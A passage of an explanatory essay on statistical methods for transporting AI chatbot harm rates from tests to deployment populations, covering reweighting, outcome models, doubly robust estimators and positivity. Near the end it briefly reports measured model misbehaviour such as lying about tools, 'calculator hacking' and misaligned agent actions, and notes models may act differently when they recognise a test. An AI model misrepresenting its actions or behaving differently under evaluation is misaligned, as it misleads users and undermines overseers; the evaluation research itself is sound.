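Dahabreh and colleagues apply their methods to a trial of heart surgery. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery or medicines alone, and 1,319 declined. Among trial patients with complete data, 17.4% of the surgery group and 20.4% of the medicines-only group died within ten years. Adjusting these figures to match the characteristics of the patients who declined gives estimates of about 18.7% and 20.1%. The estimated benefit of surgery falls from 3.0 percentage points to 1.4, but both figures have confidence intervals more than ten points wide, so the drop may be due to chance. The adjustment covers seven characteristics,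 including age and the state of the heart. It would miss other differences, such as how well the patients looked after themselves.

Carrying a result to another population also requires that being invited to a trial and taking part in it affect outcomes only through the treatment people receive, an assumption that *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) spells out. This assumption is doubtful for the supervised trials of Sona and Therabot, because even a perfectly representative sample would not show how the same people would fare without supervision.

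An exclusion criterion does not violate exchangeability if the characteristic it uses is unrelated to the outcome once the other characteristics are known. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a trial limited to certain places, when location makes no further difference to the outcome.

### Harm rates and differences between systems

A developer may want to know how often a system harms people, or only whether it harms them less often than the previous version. The comparison can be easier to carry to another population because, as Dahabreh and colleagues show, it requires a weaker assumption. The two populations may have different harm rates, as long as the difference between the two versions' rates is the same for similar people in both.

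Suppose a chatbot harms 1.0% of users in a test and its updated version harms 0.6%. The users after release are lonelier than the test users, but nobody measured this. Their loneliness adds two percentage points to the harm rate of either version, so the true rates after release are 3.0% and 2.6%. The update still prevents harm to 4 users in every 1,000, as it did in the test, but the developer would be badly wrong to say that the new version harms fewer than 1% of users.

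If loneliness triples both rates instead of adding two points, they become 3.0% and 1.8%. The difference is now 1.2 points, three times what the test found, but the ratio of the two rates is still 0.6. Both can stay the same only in special cases. Call the old version's harm rate b and the ratio r. The new version's rate is rb, and the difference is:

rb − b = (r − 1)b

If b changes and r doesn't, the difference must change too, unless r is 1 and the versions are equally harmful.

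*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which drugs for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of a stroke from about 20% to 12% in people at moderate risk and from 1.5% to 0.9% in people at mild risk. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, but the risk difference is 8 percentage points in the moderate group and 0.6 in the mild group. Doctors have to treat 13 people at moderate risk to prevent one stroke, and 167 at mild risk. Applying the 8-point reduction to the mild group would predict an impossible stroke risk of minus 6.5%.

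Ratios can also produce impossible predictions. If a drug triples a risk of 1% in one population, assuming the same ratio in a population with a risk of 40% predicts a risk of 120%. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) adds that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep the risk ratio, risk difference or odds ratio constant from one population to another.

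One alternative is to compare the shares of people who are *not* harmed. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette, which kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived. Playing raises the death rate from 1% to 17.5% in a low-risk group, and from 50% to 58.3% in a high-risk group. The ratio of death rates is therefore 17.5 in the first group and about 1.2 in the second, and the difference is 16.5 points in the first and 8.3 in the second, but the share who survive drops by a sixth in both.

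*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) turns this into a rule that goes back to a 1958 paper by Sheps. The rule assumes, roughly, that the treatment affects the same fraction of susceptible people in each population. If so, the ratio of the proportions who survive with and without treatment is stable across populations when the treatment raises a risk, and the ratio of the proportions harmed is stable when it lowers one.

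The choice can matter a lot when a chatbot is harmful. Suppose that in a trial 1% of people get worse without the chatbot and 3% get worse with it. The table shows predictions for a group in which 20% would get worse without the chatbot.

| What stays constant (invented numbers) | Predicted share who get worse with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ratio of those who get worse (3) | 60% |
| Difference (2 points) | 22% |
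| Ratio of those who don't get worse (97/99) | 21.6% |

All three assumptions fit the trial data perfectly. If the trial included groups with different starting risks, researchers could check which measure varied least among them, but extending that pattern to a group at much higher risk would still be a guess. The low predictions may not be the safest to use. With Tessa, the share of people whom diet advice would make ill was presumably much higher among women with an eating disorder, which would make all three predictions doubtful.

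Colnet and colleagues argue that the difference is generally the easiest measure to carry over, because researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the effect. For a ratio, they generally need to adjust for every characteristic that predicts the outcome and is distributed differently in the two populations. But when the outcome is yes or no, the argument holds only for some starting risks, and in Colnet and colleagues' stroke example the ratio, not the difference, stayed constant. Dahabreh and colleagues note that researchers seldom know which characteristics change an effect, and suggest including as many predictors of the outcome as possible.

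Odds ratios, which many trials report, are the most awkward measure to carry to another population. In an invented example that Colnet and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a drug multiplies the odds of an outcome by about 6 among both women and men, but by only 3.9 in the two groups combined. This can happen in a sound trial because an overall odds ratio isn't an average of the group-specific ones. Nobody could therefore find Tessa's odds ratio in a new population by averaging the odds ratios for each group over the new mix. They could instead average the outcome rates over that mix and compute the odds ratio from the results.

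### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

These calculations all assume that the same process produces the outcome in both populations. That assumption failed in the study of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues, where the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

Reweighting the scenarios cannot close this gap, because the participants faced the same ten scenarios as the models, in the same mix. If ten equally weighted scenarios average 94.9%, the lowest possible score for any one of them is 49%, with the other nine at 100%. Even putting all the weight on that scenario would give a prediction of 49%, well above 34.5%.

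In a selection diagram, a square would point at the outcome. When the researchers tested a model alone, they gave it a doctor's complete description and scored its reply. When a person used the model, that person decided what to mention, read the replies and gave their own answer. The models also sometimes gave participants misleading or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026).

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the study's data to estimate how much each change contributed.

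| What was scored | Correct | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reply to one prompt written by a doctor | 95% | |
| Model's reply to one prompt written by a participant | 83% | 12 |
| Model's performance in a conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 |
| Participant's own answer | 34% | 30 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap by using real people's messages and longer conversations. The other half depends on what people do with the replies, which a benchmark without people cannot measure. The split is even partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. In relative terms, the changes to the conversation cut the success rate by a third, and the step from conversation to answer cut what remained by almost half.

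The last 30 points are also a remainder. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, attributes them to whether patients act on what the model tells them. Some participants may have ignored a correct suggestion, but others may have been unable to pick it out from several. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each step can depend on the order of the changes. Nobody knows, for instance, how many participants would have answered correctly after reading the model's reply to a doctor's prompt.

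The gap was much smaller for deciding what to do next, such as staying at home or going to hospital. The models alone were right 56% of the time, and people using them were right 44% of the time. A developer who applied the drop measured for naming conditions to advice about seeking care would be far too pessimistic.

Multiplying the 95% by how often patients follow advice would not correct it. If they followed a doctor's advice 80% of the time, an invented figure, the result would be 76%, more than double the true figure. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two sound results can be combined into a sound conclusion only if they match in what they studied, in whom, under what conditions, with what outcome and in what period. The two results here don't match, because following a doctor's clear instruction is a different act from finding the right condition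 in a long chat.

Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because they drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

Other medical studies have found similar but smaller gaps. Raman and colleagues cite one in which models that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on real patients' records. In a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers thought more highly of notes they had written with a model's help, but the help did not make them better at deciding which patients to test.

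The models Bean and colleagues tested are well behind current ones. A newer model may ask about symptoms the user forgot to mention and state its conclusion more plainly, which would change the process again. So the 34% shouldn't be carried over to current models, just as the 95% shouldn't be carried over to people. The participants were also acting out written scenarios. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a volunteer who has just read a description, but may also be frightened or in pain.

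## Estimating harm rates in the deployment population

Suppose a developer has tested a chatbot on every relevant kind of user and can defend exchangeability, the assumption that the chatbot harms similar people at the same rate inside and outside the sample. The sample may still contain these users in different proportions from the deployment population. To estimate the harm rate in deployment, an evaluator can weight the test results to match the deployment proportions, predict outcomes for deployment users, or do both.

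### Weighting the test results

Take an invented test of 1,000 users, sorted by vulnerability, who each receive one response. The raw harm rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, but the deployment population has three times the test's share of highly vulnerable users. Weighting corrects for this by counting each result according to how much more common that type of user is in deployment:

weight = share of the deployment population / share of the evaluation sample

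weighted harm rate = (1/n) × sum over the n tests of (weight × outcome)

The outcome is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other.

| Vulnerability (invented numbers) | Tests | Harmful responses | Harm rate | Share in deployment | Weight | Harmful responses after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 60% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Medium | 150 | 3 | 2% | 25% | 1.67 | 5 |
| High | 50 | 5 | 10% | 15% | 3 | 15 |
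| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% | 100% | | 23 |

The weighted rate is 23 in 1,000, or 2.3%, nearly twice the raw rate.

Weighting usually makes an estimate less precise, because some results count several times over. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 1,317, or about 760. This figure overstates the precision of the weighted rate because the formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every group, when they vary far more among the highly vulnerable. The standard error of the weighted rate is about 0.71 percentage points, the same as a random sample of 440 deployment users would give.

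Almost two thirds of the estimate comes from 5 harmful responses among 50 people. The 95% confidence interval for that group's harm rate runs from roughly 3% to 22%. Varying that group's rate across this interval changes the overall rate from about 1.3% to about 4.1%.

The remedy is to oversample highly vulnerable users. With these harm rates, the most efficient way to divide 1,000 tests is 346 for users with low vulnerability, 286 for medium and 368 for high, which would cut the standard error by almost half. Nobody knows the harm rates before testing, but a small pilot can show roughly how to divide the tests.

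When users differ in many characteristics, there are too many types of user to list in a table. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) describe the usual solution in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. The evaluator pools the test users with a sample of deployment users and trains a model to estimate, from a person's characteristics, the probability that they came from deployment. Each test user's weight is the corresponding odds. In the example, a pool of 1,000 test users and 1,000 deployment users would contain 50 highly vulnerable people from the test and 150 from deployment, so the probability is 75% and the odds are 3, the same as the weight in the table. If the two samples differ in size, all the odds are wrong by the same factor, and rescaling the weights to average 1 removes this error.

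### Predicting outcomes in deployment

Instead of weighting the tests, an evaluator can use them to build an *outcome model*, which predicts the probability of harm from a user's characteristics. Call this prediction m(x) for a user with characteristics x. The evaluator applies the model to a sample of N deployment users, whose outcomes nobody has recorded, and averages the predictions:

predicted harm rate = (1/N) × sum over the N deployment users of m(x)

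If the model simply uses the three observed harm rates, the estimate is again 2.3%. The two methods give different estimates when the model smooths across groups. If harm rises steadily with age, for example, results from 30- and 50-year-olds help predict the rate for 40-year-olds, even if the test included few of them. This can make the estimate more precise than weighting, but the estimate will be wrong if the model has the wrong shape. Suppose the model predicts a harm rate of 4% instead of 10% for highly vulnerable users. The overall estimate then falls to 1.4%, and evaluators cannot detect the error from the deployment sample because it contains no outcomes.

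Steingrimsson and colleagues developed these formulas for clinical prediction models, but they apply to any performance measure that is an average, including a harm rate. The system under test doesn't need to be accurate, because the aim is to measure its errors. They also warn that the best model in the source data may not be the best in the target population. Suppose a second version of the chatbot has harm rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for the three groups. Its raw rate in the test is 1.3%, slightly worse than the first version's 1.2%. In deployment its rate is 1.7%, clearly better than the first version's 2.3%, so a developer who compared only the raw rates would release the wrong version.

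### The doubly robust combination

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model made on the tests:

doubly robust rate = average of m(x) over deployment + (1/n) × sum over the n tests of weight × (outcome − m(x))

Suppose the true harm rates are those in the first table. The model that puts the rate for highly vulnerable users at 4% predicts 2 harmful responses among the 50 in the test, but there were 5. The 3 extra responses each have a weight of 3, so together they add 9 in 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points, to the estimate. The table shows what happens when the model, the weights or both are wrong.

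| Outcome model (invented numbers) | Weights | Prediction | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (4% for high vulnerability) | Right | 1.4% | +0.9 points | 2.3% |
| Right | Wrong (all set to 1) | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.4% | +0.3 points | 1.7% |

In practice, neither part is exactly right, but the estimator is still useful because its error depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the weight for highly vulnerable users is 2.7 instead of 3, and the model predicts a 9% harm rate for them instead of 10%. Weighting alone or the model alone would be off by 0.15 percentage points, but the combined estimator would be off by only 0.015 points.

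This protection has limits. The combined estimate relies on the same five harmful responses among highly vulnerable users, so it does little to narrow the uncertainty about the harm rate in that group. The weights and the model also usually use the same list of characteristics, so if loneliness affects the harm rate and nobody measured it, both are wrong.

### Simulated raters

Guerdan and colleagues apply this approach to human ratings of chatbot conversations, when the raters and conversations in the test differ from those in the target population and some raters never finish. They also prompt a language model, at low cost, to rate each conversation as a person of a given age, sex and race might. The outcome model uses these simulated ratings as an additional input, and the human ratings determine how much weight the simulated ones get.

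The weights have to correct for two things at once. If a type of rating makes up a share s of the test and a share d of the target population, and raters complete a fraction c of such ratings, the correct weight is d / (s × c). The usual approach estimates the parts separately and divides, so a small error in a small c can double the weight. Guerdan and colleagues instead choose the weight b that minimizes

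s × c × b² − 2 × d × b

Setting the derivative to zero gives the correct weight, b = d / (s × c), without dividing by an uncertain estimate. For text, a model is trained to minimize the sum of this quantity over all the data.

They tested the method on synthetic data and on two sets of real conversations. They took 1,000 conversations from PRISM, using those in which users were asked to discuss controversial topics as the test set and unguided ones as the target. GPT-5 stood in for human raters and scored helpfulness from 1 to 100. For DICES, they used human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. The test conversations each contained a single type of harm, while the target conversations contained several. In both cases, the raters in the target population matched US census figures.

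The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average, across many combinations of sampling bias, dropout and quality of the simulated ratings.

| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of human ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 2% | 4% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 66% | 40% |
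| Doubly robust, weights from separate estimates | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ and RePPI also combine human ratings with a model's predictions, but they assume that the rated and unrated conversations come from the same population. The best method succeeded mainly because its intervals were centered near the true value. On DICES, its intervals were 0.09 points wide on average. The intervals around the simple average were 0.07 points wide on average and never contained the true value.

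Weighting alone did surprisingly badly on PRISM. Its average error was 25 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 10 points for simulated ratings alone and only 1.3 for the biased human sample. The weighting error may be partly because the formula divides by the number of ratings rather than by the sum of the weights. If the estimated weights average 0.7, for instance, a true mean of 70 becomes 49.

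The method breaks down gradually. Its intervals were reliable on both datasets only when the simulated ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings, and only when the test and target differed moderately. On DICES, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.43 and GPT-4o Mini 0.23, although several real models gave coverage comparable to that of artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6. Even the best method's intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time on DICES, so they missed it almost three times as often as they should. All the results assume exchangeability.

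In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) study what happens when assumptions like these fail. Simulated consumers may represent the wrong people, or they may represent the right people but give answers those people would not give. Weighting can fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires answers from real people. Their doubly robust correction also needs a record of whom the researchers invited and who responded.

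In their simulations, the correction had little bias when either the response model or the outcome model was right. But when only the outcome model was right, 95% intervals contained the truth as little as 88% of the time, so an estimate with little bias can still have a misleading margin of error. When the outcome itself affected whether people responded, the intervals contained the truth at most 0.2% of the time. A follow-up survey would have this problem if upset users were less likely to answer it. Correcting the overall figure can also make a subgroup's figure less accurate. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which such a correction increased the bias for women by 58.5%.

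### Outcomes that reviewers never recorded

Someone often decides which outcomes to record. A hospital knows a patient's blood results only if a doctor ordered the test, and an AI company may know whether a reply was harmful only if a reviewer read it. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine a correction for these missing outcomes with a correction for a different target population. Each recorded case gets the weight

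weight = (share in the target / share in the source) / probability that someone recorded the outcome

and the estimator uses these weights in the doubly robust formula.

Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on records from American intensive care units. They trained a prediction model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In one experiment, they simulated outcomes so that they would know the true error. In this simulation, older patients were at higher risk but less likely to have a recorded outcome. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, but its total error, which also includes random variation, was not always the lowest. A method that corrected only for the change of population did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrected only for missing outcomes did about as well at another.

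They then used real outcomes, such as low blood oxygen, that doctors had tested for in only some patients. At some hospitals, the corrected estimates of the model's error were much higher than the uncorrected ones. Nobody knows the true error for the untested patients, so these results show that the correction can change the estimate substantially, but not that the corrected estimate is accurate. In further simulations, all the methods became increasingly biased when an unmeasured characteristic affected both the outcome and whether anyone recorded it, or when similar patients had different risks in the two populations.

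The formula also requires positivity, which here means that every relevant type of case had some chance of review. In the Sona study, the 478 participants whose conversations clinicians did not read had no chance of review. If the clinicians had read a random tenth of those conversations, each one they read could have been counted ten times.

### Weighting scores for language models

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, extend weighting to tests in which people have checked only a random subset of the answers. A language model has scored all of them cheaply, but perhaps inaccurately. The evaluator first weights the checked answers to match a deployment profile, such as the mix of subjects or difficulty levels that users bring. The cheap scores then correct for luck in which answers people happened to check:

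adjusted rate = weighted rate among checked answers − k × (weighted average score of checked answers − weighted average score of all answers)

The number k, which the evaluator estimates from the checked answers, reflects how closely the automatic judge's scores track the human verdicts. Suppose the weighted harm rate among the checked answers is 2.3%. After weighting, the judge flags 4% of the checked answers but 3% of all answers, so the checked answers were probably a little worse than average. If k is 0.5, the adjusted rate is 2.3% − 0.5 × (4% − 3%) = 1.8%. A judge that flags too many answers has little effect on the adjusted rate, because the extra flags raise both averages and mostly cancel out.

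The gain in efficiency depends on how much of the variation in human verdicts the automatic scores explain. If people check 10% of the answers and the scores explain half of the variation, the paper's formula implies that the estimate is about 1.8 times as efficient. Zhang and colleagues measured gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight benchmarks, including school mathematics and science questions, but those experiments estimated accuracy within each subject or level and did not test the deployment-weighted score. An automatic judge may also explain less of the variation in human verdicts on subtle harms than on exam answers.

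Weights can also come from the text of prompts. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predicted how well four CodeLlama models would do on new programming benchmarks, using only the prompts and the models' scores on older benchmarks. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, estimated how much more common similar prompts were in the new benchmark, and weighted the old scores accordingly. Their predictions of code correctness were off by 1.1% on average. This is encouraging, but programming benchmarks resemble each other more than a safety test resembles ordinary conversation.

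Shi and colleagues cap extreme weights to stop a few prompts from dominating the estimate. This can dangerously understate harm rates. In the first example, capping the weights at 2 would lower the estimate from 2.3% to 1.9%, because the capped group has the highest risk. Evaluators who cap weights should therefore report the estimate with and without the cap.

### What the evaluator has to know

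All these methods require information about the deployment population, and an error in that information causes an error in the estimate. In the example, if highly vulnerable users make up 10% of the deployment population instead of 15%, and low-vulnerability users make up the difference, the harm rate is 1.8%. If they make up 20%, it is 2.8%. A developer who is unsure of the mix can publish the harm rate for each group so that readers can calculate the overall rate using their own estimates of the mix.

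Privacy rules can prevent even the developer from learning the mix of conversations. The developer cannot sort conversations it has deleted or promised not to analyze. It may still be allowed to count opted-out users by country or subscription type, and weight the remaining users to match those counts. That works only if, within each country and subscription type, users who opt out are as likely to come to harm as those who don't. This is doubtful if people opt out because they want to discuss something sensitive.

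The evaluator also has to measure characteristics the same way in the test and in deployment. A researcher can give test users a questionnaire about their mental health, but a developer usually has to infer vulnerability from what users type. Suppose the developer's classifier identifies only half of the highly vulnerable users in deployment and labels the rest as low. The apparent mix is then 67.5%, 25% and 7.5%, and the estimated harm rate falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. Using the same classifier on the test users raises the estimate only to about 1.8%, because the highly vulnerable users it misses are still more common in deployment than in the test.

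Text is harder to compare than questionnaire answers because almost every conversation is unique. Guerdan and colleagues convert each exchange into an embedding and compress it to 15 numbers. Their results were stable with 12 or more. The compression has to preserve whatever affects the outcome. If it places a veiled threat of suicide close to a quoted song lyric, the two will be weighted as the same type of conversation.

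Safety tests may also have too little in common with real conversations for weighting to help. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each of six groups of traditional tests. If an evaluator weighted 1,000 such test transcripts so that only 5.4% looked like tests, about 11 transcripts would carry almost 95% of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 12. The six groups included coding and mathematics problems, so a test made of chat prompts might overlap more with real use. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it, and weighting cannot correct for that.

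### Testing on real traffic

Developers can avoid much of this by drawing the test from actual use. Williams and colleagues did this by having new models continue real ChatGPT conversations, a method they call *deployment simulation*. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using another model to check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Because they sampled uniformly from the traffic they could use, the share of bad replies directly estimates the rate after release.

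They froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real conversations. The table shows some of the results.

| Bad replies per 100,000 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
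| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Some errors were far larger, such as the 21-fold underestimate for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search.

The method was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Many rates hardly changed, which favors that assumption.

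The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how tools worked, rather than changes in what users typed. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that the mix of conversations was fairly stable between these releases, which supports weighting by user or topic. The mix may be less stable after a major new product launches.

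The threefold underestimate for emotional reliance matters most for vulnerable users. It may occur because the simulation replaces only one reply in a user's conversation with an older model. If a new model gradually encourages a user to depend on it, the older conversations won't include the messages that user would later send. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, so this explanation is uncertain.

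The test also leaves out a lot of traffic: Temporary Chats, file attachments, business and API traffic, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's own employees, and people who don't share their data. A mental health app that another company built on OpenAI's models through the API, for example, would not be represented. Even in the remaining traffic, OpenAI says it can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

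A separate experiment simulated the use of Codex inside OpenAI, and the company has since repeated this kind of test for a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Applying this result to customers requires an argument that they use the agent in similar ways to OpenAI's staff.

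Tests built from real traffic can be unrepresentative. The same system card includes a benchmark based on real conversations in which earlier models had responded poorly, and warns that the benchmark's "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". To weight the results so that they estimate error rates in ordinary traffic, evaluators would need to know how likely each conversation was to enter the benchmark.

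Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. Williams and colleagues report that predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is a useful result for public data, although the predictions were much worse for misbehavior connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

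About two thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled contain at most two messages from the user, so they reveal little about harm that develops slowly. All WildChat users also agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, so the dataset probably contains too few sensitive ones.

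## When the excluded group is missing from the data

If a test includes 50 highly vulnerable users, weighting can make them count for more. If a screening rule turned them all away, there is nobody to weight. Positivity is the requirement that this never happens. With z standing for a person's measured characteristics, it is:

Pr(in the sample | z) > 0 for every z found in the target population

A strict exclusion criterion makes this probability zero for some values of z. The requirement covers only values of z that occur in the target population, so a sample may also include kinds of people whom that population lacks, and they get a weight of zero.

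An excluded group can't be weighted, because that would mean dividing by its share of the sample, which is zero. Evaluators can easily overlook this problem because the other weights still look reasonable. In the invented test of 1,000 users described earlier, highly vulnerable people make up 15% of the deployment population and the weighted harm rate is 2.3%. Removing the 50 highly vulnerable users leaves 950 tests and 7 harmful responses. Weighting these to match the other 85% of the deployment population gives a harm rate of 0.94%, less than half the correct figure. Yet the effective sample size is 834, or 88% of the tests, compared with 76% when the test included the vulnerable users, so by that measure the estimate has improved.

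### Excluded by rule or absent by chance

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two reasons a group may be missing from the data. If the group could not have been in the data, they call the problem a deterministic violation of positivity. If it could have been but happened not to be, they call the problem a stochastic violation, which is the only kind that more data can solve.

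OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 22% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 10,000 would include about 15. A study that excludes these users will have none, however large its sample.

An evaluator can't tell from the data alone which problem they have. Zivich, Cole and Westreich give an example in which all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics received a treatment. This would always happen if a rule required the treatment, but it would also happen 86% of the time if each person had a 1% chance of not receiving it. Telling the two apart requires knowing how people got into the sample, so evaluators should keep a record of every rule they applied.

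When a group is absent by chance, researchers can also merge it with a similar group or fit a model that uses data from neighboring groups. Flexible machine learning methods still require assumptions here. In the same example, one algorithm gave usable estimates when each cluster had to contain at least ten people. When the minimum was five, it estimated a probability of zero, so the weighting formula involved dividing by zero.

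The problem is milder when the group has only a few members in the data. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that using human labels to correct a model's predictions becomes unreliable in groups with few labels, which may be the groups where the predictions are worst.

Some exclusion rules also let in people they were meant to keep out. For example, Woebot's self-harm classifier flagged users who had passed the screening. An evaluator could treat such people as stand-ins for those who failed the screening, but they may be less ill or better at hiding their illness.

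### A trial with the women removed

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, compared several ways to handle a missing group by removing one whose results they already had. The GetTested trial sent people text messages offering either a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections or testing at a walk-in clinic, and recorded who got tested within six weeks. The researchers removed all the women, which left 1,016 men. Among these men, 53% of those offered a home kit got tested, compared with 21% of those offered walk-in testing.

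They then simulated 1,000 patients at a different clinic, 57% of them women, and tried to estimate how much home kits would increase testing there, adjusting only for age and gender. The original trial, with the women included, provided the benchmark.

One response is to narrow the question to the clinic's male patients. The clinic can answer that from the trial, but it still has to decide what to offer women. If it applies the men's result to everyone, it overstates the benefit, because home kits helped men more than women.

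An analyst could instead estimate the benefit for the whole clinic but leave gender out of the adjustment, averaging the men's results at each age over the ages of all the patients. This assumes that home kits raise testing by the same number of percentage points in men and women of the same age. The result overstated the benefit by about as much as narrowing the question did, because the clinic's men and women had the same mix of ages.

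The researchers' own proposal is to add outside knowledge about women through an explicit model. In one version:

log odds of getting tested = part estimated from the men + β0 × woman + β1 × woman × home kit

"Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "home kit" is 1 for people offered one. β0 describes how women differ from men when offered walk-in testing, and β1 describes how the effect of a home kit differs between women and men. Neither number can be estimated from a trial without women, so the analyst must choose a plausible range for each, based on other studies or expert opinion. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times and recalculates the effect each time. The final interval reflects uncertainty about β0 and β1 as well as sampling error.

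With accurate inputs, the model's estimate nearly matched the full trial's, though it was less precise. The average value of β1 was −0.63, so the odds ratio for home kits was about half as large in women as in men. When the researchers reversed the signs, as if home kits helped women more, the model overestimated the benefit.

Zivich and colleagues point out that anyone who narrows the population or ignores gender, and then applies the result to the whole clinic, is still using the same model of women, with β0 and β1 fixed at zero. In their words, "complexity of implementation is often confused with strength of assumptions". Likewise, a developer who excludes people at risk of suicide from a test and then quotes the harm rate for all users is assuming, usually without saying so, that the difference between the two groups is exactly zero.

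The researchers also ran 2,000 simulated trials with a known true effect of 21.7 percentage points. Here, the accurate inputs came from a separate simulated trial of 2,000 people that included women.

| How the analyst handled the missing women | Average error, in points | Average width of the 95% interval, in points | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the men's result to everyone | +10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
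| Ignored gender | +10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
| Outside model, wide range centered on zero | +7.8 | 43.0 | 100% |
| Outside model, accurate inputs | −0.2 | 16.8 | 98% |
| Outside model, inputs with the wrong sign | +20.5 | 16.3 | 0% |

Wrong inputs produced about twice the error of ignoring gender, and the intervals were as narrow as those from accurate inputs. The analyst could not have detected the problem from the men's data. Most analysts could not expect inputs as good as the accurate ones, which came from the deleted women themselves or from a large trial in a matching population. The study therefore shows that an outside model works when good information exists, but finding that information is a separate problem. The wide range centered on zero is the safest choice for an analyst who knows little, although its interval is almost four times as wide.

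### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who has no outside information can still calculate how low or high the overall harm rate could be. No group's harm rate can be below 0% or above 100%, so the evaluator puts each extreme into the formula for the overall rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measured rate is 0.2% and the test excluded 2% of users:

lowest overall rate = 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 0% = 0.196%

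highest overall rate = 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.196%

If good evidence shows that the excluded group's rate is between 1% and 10%, the overall rate is between 0.216% and 0.396%. The width of this overall range, 0.18 percentage points, is the excluded share (2%) multiplied by the width of the excluded group's range (9 points).

These bounds treat the measured rate as exact. If that rate came from 20 harmful outcomes in 10,000 tests, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12% to 0.31%. Allowing for this sampling error widens the range from 0.216–0.396% to about 0.14–0.50%.

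Tight bounds on the overall rate give little information about a small excluded group. Leaving out the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning adds at most 0.15 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall rate, but the rate among those users could be anything from 0% to 100%.

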